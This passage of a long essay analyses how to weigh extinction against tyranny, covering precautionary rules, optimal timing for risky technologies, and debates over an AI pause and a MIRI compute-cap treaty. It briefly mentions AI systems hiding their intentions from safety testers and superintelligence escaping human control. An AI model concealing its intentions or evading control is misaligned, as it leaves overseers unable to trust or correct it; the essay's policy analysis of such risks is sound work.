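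A strong precautionary principle cannot settle the choice between control and freedom, because it would forbid both research that might produce a devastating weapon and a surveillance system that might produce a permanent dictatorship. Buying insurance seems prudent because the premium is small compared with the possible loss, but protection against either of these dangers would itself carry a chance of losing everything.

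Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposed two narrower principles: regulators should take special precautions against the worst outcomes when a catastrophe is possible, and when they know little about the likelihood or size of an irreversible harm, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. These principles are useful when only one option risks such harm. A short pause in a dangerous line of research, for example, may cost money and delay some benefits, but people can usually make up the loss. The principles are less useful for a choice between extinction and permanent tyranny, because both are catastrophic and irreversible.

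### When nobody knows the odds

The model needs probabilities, and there may be no sound basis for any. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, people can list the possible outcomes but cannot say how likely each one is. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) thinks most people could say only that the chance of at least 100 million people being alive in 10,000 years is above zero and below 100 per cent. He also quotes Jon Elster, who doubted that anyone would act on a political scientist's estimate of whether Norway will be a democracy or a dictatorship in the year 3000. Caplan's 5 per cent is a similar kind of estimate.

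Treating every outcome as equally likely makes the probabilities depend on how one lists the outcomes. If the list is extinction, tyranny and neither, each gets a probability of one third. Splitting tyranny into religious and secular kinds raises its total probability to a half, although nobody has learned anything new. Sunstein calls this approach essentially arbitrary.

Another rule, called maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls thought this made most sense when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to defend a version of the precautionary principle, adding that the threat must be realistic.

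The choice between control and catastrophe clearly meets only the first of Rawls's conditions. People care a great deal about the freedom and prosperity they would lose under a Panopticon, and the Panopticon's own worst outcome is also unacceptable. If a Panopticon reduced the chance of extinction without eliminating it, extinction would remain the worst outcome either way, and maximin would not favour either option. If permanent tyranny were worse than extinction, and only strict control could lead to it, maximin would favour freedom.

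Sunstein defends maximin against the common criticism that it requires infinite risk aversion. He thinks this criticism assumes that the probabilities are known. But he would not apply maximin automatically, and suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and what people would lose by avoiding it. Regulators can sometimes answer these questions without knowing the probabilities. For example, secure storage for dangerous germs costs little and would be hard for a tyrant to abuse, whereas a global network of cameras would be expensive and very useful to a tyrant.

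Total ignorance is also rarer than partial ignorance. Sunstein thinks regulators can often put limits on a probability, and may then find that one policy is better throughout the range. In the basic model, raising *c* from 0 to 0.6 cuts the risk of catastrophe by almost 17 percentage points. This is worthwhile if full control carries less than about a 28 per cent risk of tyranny, so a government that knew only that this risk was between 2 and 20 per cent could still go ahead. But if the original risk of catastrophe might be anywhere from 1 to 20 per cent, the government couldn't tell whether this much control would help or harm.

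### Anticipation and resilience

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, drew a different lesson from uncertainty. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he distinguished anticipation, which means predicting a danger and preventing it, from resilience, the ability to cope with whatever happens and recover from it. He thought societies usually learn to be safe through trial and error, and that a rule against trying anything until somebody has proved it harmless would stop them learning and use up wealth and knowledge that could have helped with dangers nobody had predicted. Sunstein cites the book for the point that attempts to secure safety can increase danger.

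The case for resilience is strongest when people cannot tell which danger is coming. Suppose there are ten possible disasters, one of them will happen, and a government can afford to prevent only three. If it chooses at random, it has a 30 per cent chance of preventing the right one. It would do better on average to spend the money on food stores, hospitals and repair crews, if these would halve the damage from any of the ten. If it could predict the disaster with 90 per cent accuracy, prevention would be the better choice. Wildavsky accepted that anticipation is right for dangers that people can predict well and know how to prevent.

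People can learn from trial and error only if some of them survive the error. Halving the damage from a severe pandemic might save civilisation, but it would not help against a disaster that would still kill everyone at half its severity. Anticipation therefore has a larger role in preventing extinction than in most of the regulation that Wildavsky studied.

Resilience has a political advantage, though, because it creates few powers that a tyrant could seize. A government can stockpile food or vaccines without watching what people do at home. A country that recovers quickly from a disaster may also have less reason to extend its emergency powers.

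### How much should reversibility count?

*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) distinguishes two meanings of irreversibility. The first, from economics, concerns the value of keeping options open while people learn more. Somebody might buy land that contains gold even if mining it would lose money today, because the price of gold might rise. Similarly, a government might act first and learn later, as Sunstein describes it, by paying for precautions now so that it can still prevent a harm if later research shows it to be serious.

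Extinction would leave people no options, and a permanent tyranny would leave them hardly any. The value of keeping options open is therefore a reason both to act early against a possible catastrophe and to prefer controls that people can repeal.

Suppose a new technology has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and scientists will know in ten years. Controls on it carry a 0.1 per cent chance each year of turning into a permanent tyranny. If a government keeps the controls for a century whatever the scientists find, the total risk of tyranny is about 9.5 per cent. If it keeps them for a century only if the technology proves dangerous, and otherwise repeals them after ten years, the total risk is about 2.7 per cent. Both policies give the same protection if the technology is dangerous.

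The second meaning of irreversibility comes from environmental ethics. When a species dies out, people lose something that differs in kind from money and that nothing else can fully replace. Sunstein thinks this meaning affects how people should think about a loss, but does not determine how much they should spend to prevent it. Calling tyranny "half as bad" as extinction raises the same difficulty. The phrase gives the model a number, but people who value liberty and survival in different ways may reasonably reject any fixed rate of exchange between the two.

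Option value is a useful practical guide, but it depends on governments repealing the controls. If they repealed them after only half of the false alarms, the risk of tyranny in the example would be 6.1 per cent instead of 2.7. A law under which the controls expire unless parliament votes to renew them is therefore much better than a promise to end them later. Even such a law may be too weak if the public never learns that the controls exist, as with the NSA's collection of telephone records before Snowden.

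## When is taking a risk better than waiting?

Governments usually keep their options open by waiting, but they stay exposed to background risk. Some technologies might remove much of that risk but might also cause a catastrophe when first used. The best time to use one depends on how fast it is becoming safer, how dangerous it is to wait, and whether we count the interests of people who do not exist yet.

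### What a delay costs

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying the settlement of space. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so delay wastes energy that could support people. Even on his more cautious estimate, each second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses about 100 trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, although a utilitarian might think humanity should hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of the future, while an existential catastrophe wastes nearly all of it. He thought that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years, since 1 per cent of a future that could last a billion years is 10 million years.

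This argument is based on an impersonal view. Bostrom noted in the same paper that a person-affecting view also gives a reason for speed, because people alive today might live extremely long lives if the technology arrived in time.

The argument also assumes that humanity survives the delay. Even if the risk of extinction were only 0.001 per cent per century, humanity would have just a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10 million years. On an impersonal view, this background risk is therefore a much stronger reason not to wait than the starlight wasted during the delay.

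### The great downside dilemma

In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Seth Baum (2014) considered technologies that would greatly improve human life if they worked and might end civilisation if they failed. He compared using one to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone poor and seriously ill might reasonably accept, because they have less to lose and more to gain.

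One of Baum's examples is a plan to cool the Earth by spraying particles into the stratosphere to block some sunlight. The particles fall out within about five to ten years, so people would have to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic stopped the flights, temperatures would shoot up just as the survivors were trying to recover. Baum cites estimates that the chance of nuclear war is between 0.1 and 1 per cent a year. Over 500 years of spraying, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be between 39 and 99 per cent.

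Baum thinks civilisation could plausibly survive ordinary global warming but collapse under the sudden warming that would follow if stratospheric geoengineering were halted. If so, it might be right never to start geoengineering, however painful the warming became. In 2014 he thought nobody knew enough to decide, and he saw no need to decide yet.

Baum's other main example is AGI. Suppose it had a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 50 per cent chance of doubling the population with no loss in quality of life. The expected population would be the same with or without AGI, so Baum asks whether people should be indifferent to building it. He also imagines that, without AGI, humanity has a 60 per cent chance of dying out from something else. If a successful AGI would remove those other dangers, building it would raise the chance of survival from 40 to 50 per cent.

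This makes the gamble look sensible, but only because the choice is between taking it now and never taking it. If ten more years of research would cut the risk from AGI to 20 per cent, waiting would probably be much better. Baum also points out that improving the world in other ways can make such gambles less tempting, since a prosperous and peaceful civilisation has less reason to take desperate risks.

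### A rule for when to act

Let *d* be the background hazard per year and *p* the transition risk of using the technology. Research reduces *p* at a steady rate *g*. The chance of surviving a wait of *t* years and then the transition is e^(−*dt*)(1 − *p*).

Each extra year of waiting reduces the transition risk *p* by about *gp*, where *g* is the fraction by which that risk falls each year. It also reduces the chance of a good outcome by about *d*(1 − *p*), where *d* is the yearly chance of a background catastrophe, because such a catastrophe only makes a difference if the technology would otherwise have worked. The best time to take the risk is when these two amounts are equal, which is when *p* = *d*/(*g* + *d*).

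If a technology's transition risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, and the background hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, the rule is to wait until the transition risk is about 1 per cent, which takes 30 years. After ten years, the transition risk is still about 7 per cent. Another year of research then removes 0.7 percentage points of it, while the extra year of background hazard adds less than 0.1 points. After 30 years, another year of research removes only about 0.1 points, roughly as much as the background hazard adds.

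Waiting may require controls to stop anyone from using the technology early. If those controls add a 0.4 per cent annual chance of lasting tyranny, *d* rises to 0.5 per cent and the best wait falls to about 14 years. Someone who ignored the danger of tyranny and waited the full 30 years would have an 85 per cent chance of a good outcome, compared with 89 per cent for the shorter wait.

The answer changes again for someone who cares only about living to see the benefits. A person with an average of 40 years left has roughly a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. When *d* is 2.5 per cent, the rule's threshold is exactly 20 per cent, so that person should act at once.

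| Annual hazard while waiting | Best wait | Transition risk at the end | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 years | 1% | 96% |
| 0.5% (with controls that may lead to tyranny) | 14 years | 5% | 89% |
| 2.5% (one person's own mortality) | None | 20% | 80% |

Dangerous controls are much harder to justify when research is slow. If research cut the transition risk by only 1 per cent a year, the best wait would be 79 years, ignoring the risk of tyranny that the controls add. Once that risk is included, it would be best to act at once, because the controls would create danger faster than the research removed it.

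The rule assumes that success removes all later danger, that research progresses steadily, and that a single decision-maker controls the timing. The last assumption fails when a government has rivals, because it cannot make them wait. The rule also treats all failures as equally bad, so a tyranny worse than extinction would need extra weight.

Its most important assumption is that the background hazard never falls. With a constant hazard, humanity dies out eventually, so even a technology with a 99 per cent risk would be worth trying if it could never become safer. But suppose better institutions could reduce the hazard so quickly that the total risk over all future time was only 10 per cent. Humanity would then have a 90 per cent chance of surviving without the technology, and would never have a reason to use one whose risk stayed at 20 per cent.

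A model Binder published in 2021 has the same structure. In Bostrom's summary, the time to act is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. This is the same condition as the rule above if "safety" means the chance of success, 1 − *p*. Binder's model also covers research that speeds up or slows down.

Both versions imply that people who fear for their own survival will act earlier than is best for everyone else. A government that saw a 1 per cent chance each year of its own destruction would go ahead once the transition risk had fallen to 9 per cent. Humanity as a whole, with a background hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, would do better to wait until the transition risk had fallen to 1 per cent.

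### Bostrom's case for a shorter wait

In his 2026 paper on superintelligence, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are already alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He therefore compares developing superintelligence to heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, since a patient who waits for a more skilful surgeon may die first. He and Baum disagree less than the two comparisons suggest, because Baum's gambler may also be seriously ill.

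Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies. If the probability of failure is *x*, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so *x* must be below about 97 per cent.

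The threshold is so high because the assumed gain is so large. If superintelligence extended average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be 33 per cent. It would rise to 67 per cent if life after the launch were also twice as good.

Once waiting is an option, the acceptable risk is usually much lower. Bostrom's formula for the best delay is the rule above with a small correction for the deaths that would still occur after a successful launch. It gives the following results.

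| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 7 months |
| 20% | Launch at once | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch at once | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is very high and progress is neither very fast nor negligible. If progress is fast, researchers soon finish most of the work, and if progress is slow, the deaths during a delay outweigh the improvements in the technology. If the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, the formula favours launching as soon as the risk is below 69 per cent.

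Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, because centuries of extra life count for less while the danger of dying soon still counts almost fully. With a 3 per cent annual discount rate, an initial risk of 20 per cent and 10 per cent annual progress, the best delay rises from 8 months to 2.6 years. But an impatient person also wants a better life sooner. If life after the launch were twice as good, launching at once would be best at the same discount rate.

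Bostrom's delays are too short because he gives everybody a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. This produces the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the near future. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76 per cent of the world's population each year. At roughly that rate, the best delay for a 20 per cent risk with 10 per cent annual progress is about ten years rather than eight months.

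Bostrom's more detailed version divides the work into stages. He expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can study the system and use it in their research. He expects progress to slow after a year or so, when they have solved the easier problems. In most of his scenarios, it is best to pause for a few months or years once the system exists, and it can be worth hurrying through the earlier stages to get there, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

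During the pause, developers could also test the system. Bostrom's model starts with seven equally likely levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, which average 50 per cent. The probability that a system fails a test equals its risk. One pass would lower the average estimate to about 20 per cent, and one failure would raise it to about 80. Developers should therefore decide in advance how they will respond to the results, instead of fixing a date. Deciding in advance only helps if they are willing to stop when the tests go badly.

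The best launch date for a person depends on their age. With 10 per cent annual progress, Bostrom's formula gives a threshold of about 48 per cent for someone with ten years left to live and 13 per cent for someone with sixty. The poor and the sick also have more to gain from an early launch. If policymakers give extra weight to people who are badly off, in line with many theories of justice, the best date is even earlier.

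Bostrom leaves future generations for later work and says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy. He also lists many ways an attempt to pause could backfire, including that the controls might lead towards totalitarianism.

### Whose interests, and whose consent?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is shocked that Bostrom left out future generations, after his earlier work did so much to draw attention to them. He thinks the paper's stated limits make it easy for Bostrom to disown reckless conclusions. If a policymaker acts on the paper, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one ethical view implies. Häggström replies that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if they may never have time to publish the rest.

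Häggström also objects that the model includes people's well-being but largely leaves out what they want. He suspects the average person would react with disbelief and insults if asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch a superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

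Critics online raised similar objections to the paper. Some pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Others said that people want the world to outlast them, and that ignoring this desire determines the answer before any calculation.

Bostrom replied that he does not regard the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible mixture of views. He added that philosophers often learn something by working out one part at a time. He also argued that governments act more as though they served their present citizens than all possible future people, since they spend far more on current services than on nuclear waste or climate change. On consent, he said that analyzing the trade-offs can inform a decision regardless of who should make it.

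His point about governments is fair, but it doesn't justify giving future people no weight. One critic suggested asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. Most would surely call it a catastrophe, even though nobody alive would die sooner. The paper is best read as describing what people alive today stand to gain or lose personally, which is only one of the things they care about.

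Another objection is that the model treats universal death as the worst outcome. An AI that obeyed its owners perfectly might let them dominate everyone else for ever, which could be worse. If failure meant 1,400 years of a life as bad as the hoped-for life is good, the highest risk of failure worth taking would fall from 97 per cent to about 49 per cent.

Several readers also asked why people should risk building superintelligence to extend their lives when they could do more research on ageing instead. Bostrom agreed that success in such research would favour a longer wait. He calculates that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years, they would lose less by waiting 50 years than they now lose by waiting ten. But research on ageing has progressed slowly so far.

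### How much is a richer world worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones weighs faster economic growth against the risk of extinction. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year that people use it. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times what the average person consumes in a year. That multiple rises as people get richer, so they have more to lose. In the model, they should stop using the AI when the multiple reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the annual risk of extinction.

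How long people should use the AI depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model. If the annual risk of extinction is 1 per cent and *γ* is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer at a one in three risk of extinction. If *γ* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, they should not use the AI at all for either value of *γ*.

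In a second model, people run the risk only once. Jones calculates the largest chance of extinction worth accepting if AI brings 10 per cent growth, and if it brings unlimited wealth immediately. He then repeats the calculation assuming that AI also halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| *γ* | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited wealth and half the death rate |
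|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth is not worth much risk, because welfare has an upper limit. But longer life raises the acceptable risk to more than a quarter, because an extra year of life offsets a lost one directly, however rich people are.

Placing more weight on the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. With *γ* at 2 and unlimited wealth, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 per cent if AI does not affect the death rate. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because Jones assumes that all future generations would live longer too.

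That last result only seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*, because it assumes a choice between taking the risk now and never taking it. If scientists could offer the same long lives 50 years later at a much lower risk, only the people who died in the meantime would miss out, and nearly all future generations would still benefit. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until nobody can reduce the risk any further, and that his results apply to the decision after that.

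Houlden's extension of the model, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, allows safety to improve during a pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported that the original code could settle on a choice that was better than similar ones but not the best overall, and that with corrected code a pause was best in some cases. This mistake is easy to make because a pause of a month may do no good even when a pause of several years would do a lot.

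Jones also assumes that a 10 per cent chance of everyone dying is no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same either way. He notes that many people disagree and would accept less risk of extinction. *Astronomical Waste* gives them a reason, because if only 10 per cent die, the survivors can still have descendants.

### Extinction, misery and attitudes to risk

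All these models maximise some kind of average, but a cautious person may reasonably prefer a lower average with less chance of a very bad result. Richard Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, showed that this kind of caution can lead to the disturbing conclusion that we should hasten human extinction rather than delay it.

Pettigrew imagines four futures. In the best, ten billion people at a time live wonderful lives for a billion years. In the worst, just as many live in constant pain for just as long, perhaps as the slaves of a small oligarchy. In the other two, humanity dies out within a century or has a middling future. He treats the middling future as by far the most likely, and gives the best future a chance of one in 100,000 and the worst a chance of one in ten million.

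A donor can support a charity that makes extinction slightly less likely or one that works for a peaceful end to humanity. Reducing the chance of extinction makes the best and worst futures more likely by the same proportion. Since the best future is a hundred times as likely as the worst, someone who maximises expected value would support the first charity.

Pettigrew argues that morality does not require people to maximise expected value. Most of us think it reasonable to choose a certain 30 units of something good over an even chance of 100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 50 on average. Philosophers such as Lara Buchak have developed rules that allow this by giving more weight to bad outcomes. A simple version squares the probability of getting at least a given amount. The even chance of 100 then counts as a quarter, which makes the gamble worth 25, less than the certain 30.

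Under this rule, the best future's weight falls from one in 100,000 to one in ten billion. The worst future's weight roughly doubles, to two in ten million, because the rule squares the chance of avoiding that future, which is very close to 1. The worst future now has 2,000 times the weight of the best, so the donor should support the charity that wants humanity to end.

Pettigrew doesn't conclude that anybody should do this. Many readers will think the argument reveals a flaw in the theory of value behind it, and he remains agnostic. The result also depends on his guesses about very unlikely futures and on the assumption that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest happiness is good.

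One argument for caution is that a moral choice should reflect the risk attitudes of everyone it affects, with extra weight for the cautious. According to *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Buchak thinks morality requires great caution by default, especially in decisions that mainly affect future people. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) doubt that this idea can be applied to people who don't exist yet, because present choices also affect what those people will be like.

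They give the example of a woman who can have a child now or in ten years. A child born now would have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. A child born later would certainly have a satisfactory life and would grow up to love risk. Whichever she chooses, she will have been wrong by her child's standards, because the cautious child's attitude to risk favours waiting and the risk-loving child's favours the gamble.

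Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also argue that even very cautious people should not try to hasten extinction. They could instead work directly against whatever might make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism. If both approaches reduced the chance of misery equally, the direct one would always be better, because it would leave people with a decent future. Trying to end humanity could also make misery more likely. Too few people would agree to stop having children, so anyone determined to succeed would probably need weapons or environmental destruction, and some survivors might end up under a brutal regime.

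This defeats the case for hastening extinction, but caution can still affect the choice between strict control and a dangerous technology. Suppose a good future is worth 100, extinction zero and tyranny −100. Control offers a 90 per cent chance of the good future and a 10 per cent chance of tyranny. The technology offers an 80 per cent chance of the good future and a 20 per cent chance of extinction. Both options are worth 80 on average, so an expected-value maximiser would be indifferent.

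A cautious person who squared the probabilities would value control at 62 and the technology at 64, and so would choose the technology despite its higher chance of failure. If life under the tyranny were only as bad as extinction, the same person would value control at 81 and easily choose it.

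## Would halting advanced AI require a police state?

The dispute over strict control is now mainly about AI. In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, and others called for an indefinite ban. Later that year, in a debate on the EA Forum, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that an indefinite ban would probably require a worldwide police state to last more than a few decades.

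### Barnett's argument

Barnett was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm. He objected to open-ended restrictions that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. He put the chance that society would impose them at 10 to 50 per cent.

His argument starts from the falling cost of training AI. Based on one estimate of how much computing the human brain does, he thought about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations should eventually be enough to train a system as capable as a person. In 2023 that much computing cost about $1 million. Nobody knew how to build such a system so cheaply, but the price of computing had halved every two or three years since 1945. If an international ban raised the price of hardware by 1,000 per cent, further falls in the price of computing could cancel the increase within about a decade.

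Algorithms were improving even faster. In image recognition, the computing needed to reach a given standard was halving about every nine months. If both trends continued, a system that cost $100 million to train would cost about $250,000 to train after five years and $600 after ten. Inspectors could begin with the data centres of a few large companies, but they would later have to watch universities and small firms, and eventually anyone with a computer.

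To halt advanced AI, governments would have to stop people from improving the algorithms. Much of that work consists of small experiments and papers that researchers post online, so a ban would suppress what most people regard as free speech. The ban would also have to cover every country. Barnett thought a country that ignored it might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He pointed out that governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, which gain far less by refusing to cooperate. Enforcing the ban might mean going to war with countries that would not join.

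This resembles Bostrom's argument about easily made weapons, and Barnett quoted his description of the High-tech Panopticon. But a ban on AI would have to restrain many more people, because very few people want to destroy a city, while many would like to own a machine that could do almost any job. However, not every illegal AI system would cause a disaster, whereas almost every home-made nuclear bomb could destroy a city.

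Barnett also doubted that a temporary ban would stay temporary. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. Before lifting a ban on AI, regulators might demand proof that new systems were safe. Because a system might hide its intentions, Barnett thought such proof could take decades or even centuries.

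He would have accepted a police state to prevent a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he thought the evidence for such a catastrophe was far too weak. He recalled that Bertrand Russell, a pacifist during the First World War, argued between 1945 and 1948 for threatening Moscow with a nuclear attack unless it accepted a world government. Russell believed nuclear annihilation was otherwise inevitable, and so far he has been wrong.

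Nora Belrose, another AI researcher in the debate, thought a worldwide pause was unlikely. She argued that if one did happen, the institutions that enforced it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny. She did not estimate this risk and relied on Barnett for the details. Most of her own argument was about pauses in only some countries, which she expected to drive the least cautious researchers abroad or underground.

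### Would governments go that far?

One critic replied that governments and the public would abandon a ban before they accepted totalitarian rule. Barnett answered that totalitarianism is not far-fetched, since about a quarter of the world's people live in closed autocracies, where rulers face no real elections. But most closed autocracies are much less intrusive than a Panopticon, and none could impose one on the rest of the world.

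If the critic is right, an indefinite ban would probably collapse, but it might still be worthwhile. Suppose that AI would carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe if somebody built it now, and that a ban could last twenty years before it needed mass surveillance. Suppose also that governments would then drop the ban 95 per cent of the time and create a permanent police state the other 5 per cent. If safety research cut the remaining risk from AI by 10 per cent each year during the ban, the risk of either catastrophe or tyranny would fall from 20 per cent to about 7. If research cut it by only 1 per cent each year, the overall risk would stay at about 20 per cent.

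Belrose expected research to go slowly during a pause, because scientists could test their ideas only on existing systems. She thought AI safety work had produced very little before 2020, when researchers had no powerful systems to study. She also warned of a sudden jump when the pause ended. If chips kept improving at their usual rate, they would be 16 times as fast after ten years, and developers could use all that extra power immediately. Both points are reasons to doubt the more hopeful calculation, though a treaty could also restrict chips and allow controlled safety experiments.

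Others replied that a pause doesn't have to be indefinite. In 1974, scientists agreed to suspend some experiments that combined genes from different organisms, and they resumed them once they had safety rules. Barnett accepted that some moratoriums end quickly. Other moratoriums have lasted for decades without producing a police state, including the ban on testing nuclear weapons above ground and many countries' bans on human cloning. But a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is easy to detect, and cloning a person would bring little profit. Advanced AI would be more profitable than either, and much easier to hide once it could run on ordinary computers.

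### Watching the chips

Until that happens, governments could enforce a ban mainly by controlling chips. Companies train the most powerful systems on thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a few suppliers. A large data centre also uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, drew on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to propose a worldwide limit on the computing used to train AI.

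A much more detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence until it was safe to continue, potentially for decades. The paper measures computing hardware in H100s, a unit named after one of Nvidia's AI chips.

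| Activity | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new system with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Training a new system with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only approved methods |
| Training a new system with fewer than 10²² operations | Free |
| Further training of a system that predates the treaty, with more than 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared facility open to inspectors |

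The limit of 10²⁴ operations is slightly below what some near-leading systems used in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, used about three times as many. Barnett thought 10²⁴ operations might eventually be enough for human-level AI, so the treaty would be safe at this limit only if algorithms stopped improving long before then.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. The chips could perform 10²² operations in about a week, but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone who stayed just within the hardware limit would therefore take a long time to break the ban on large training runs.

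Countries would have 120 days to find their larger clusters and move them into declared facilities. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, but finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may become quite difficult. For the smaller ones, governments would have to rely on sales records, compulsory reporting, informers and police investigations. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve, in person, every training run between the two limits.

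The penalties would fall mainly on countries. Those that stayed outside the treaty could not buy AI chips, and those that broke it would face diplomatic pressure and then economic sanctions. If those measures failed, other members could take further action to disrupt the work. Scher and colleagues do not say how far this could go, but they note that a data centre is easier to disable if its chips are all in one place. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an airstrike.

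War would be a serious danger under such a treaty, but controlling chips alone wouldn't require anything like Bostrom's Panopticon. People could keep using existing AI systems, and most would never meet an inspector. International inspectors already monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities without surveilling ordinary citizens.

### Watching the researchers

The treaty would also have to control people, because better algorithms would undermine the limits on chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep the same protection, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years. After about two and a half years, even one H100 would exceed the limit. A breakthrough could shorten this timeline. By another estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind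 modern language models, by itself reduced the computing needed about sevenfold.

They accept Barnett's main premise that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithms kept improving. They doubt that anyone could monitor all those computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Instead, they propose banning research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify, and enforcing the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research.

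Watching 20,000 specialists is much less oppressive than watching eight billion people, but it is less reliable than counting chips, because a researcher can have an idea without buying anything. If one in a thousand of them broke the ban each year, there would be 20 violations, and nobody could take back a discovery once it was on the internet. The number of people to watch would grow if AI made it easier for amateurs to do this research.

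Even an imperfect ban could delay the danger for a long time. If it slowed algorithmic progress to a tenth of its usual rate, a single H100 would become too powerful after about 25 years instead of two and a half. That might be long enough to make advanced AI safe. If it wasn't, the authorities would have to choose, as Barnett describes, between monitoring ordinary computers and giving up the ban.

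Cheaper hardware would cause a similar problem. If computing prices kept halving every two and a half years, hardware as powerful as 16 H100s would cost about $31,000 after ten years and $2,000 after twenty. Under the treaty, inspectors would track new AI chips from the factory to a declared facility. But the chips in gaming computers do much the same arithmetic, so inspectors would eventually have to track those too, unless the treaty also held back the development of better chips.

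Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the power to monitor AI training and track researchers. They argue that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because a private company might build a superintelligence that obeyed perhaps one to ten people. They suggest limiting these powers to a narrow purpose, making them transparent and sharing control among several countries.

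This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to make a superintelligence that reliably obeys anyone. In their view, racing ahead would usually end in extinction rather than dictatorship. That is still a strong reason for a ban, even one that carries some risk of tyranny, but it is not evidence that a ban would reduce that risk. People who expect AI to be fairly obedient have more reason to worry about its owners and less reason to want a decades-long ban.

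### Secrecy and military exemptions

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do harm, several of which involve secrecy. Some countries might sign an agreement and continue in secret, or go to war because they suspected others of doing so. Developers might also move to less scrupulous countries. The ban would then slow down the people who obeyed it while others kept developing the technology.

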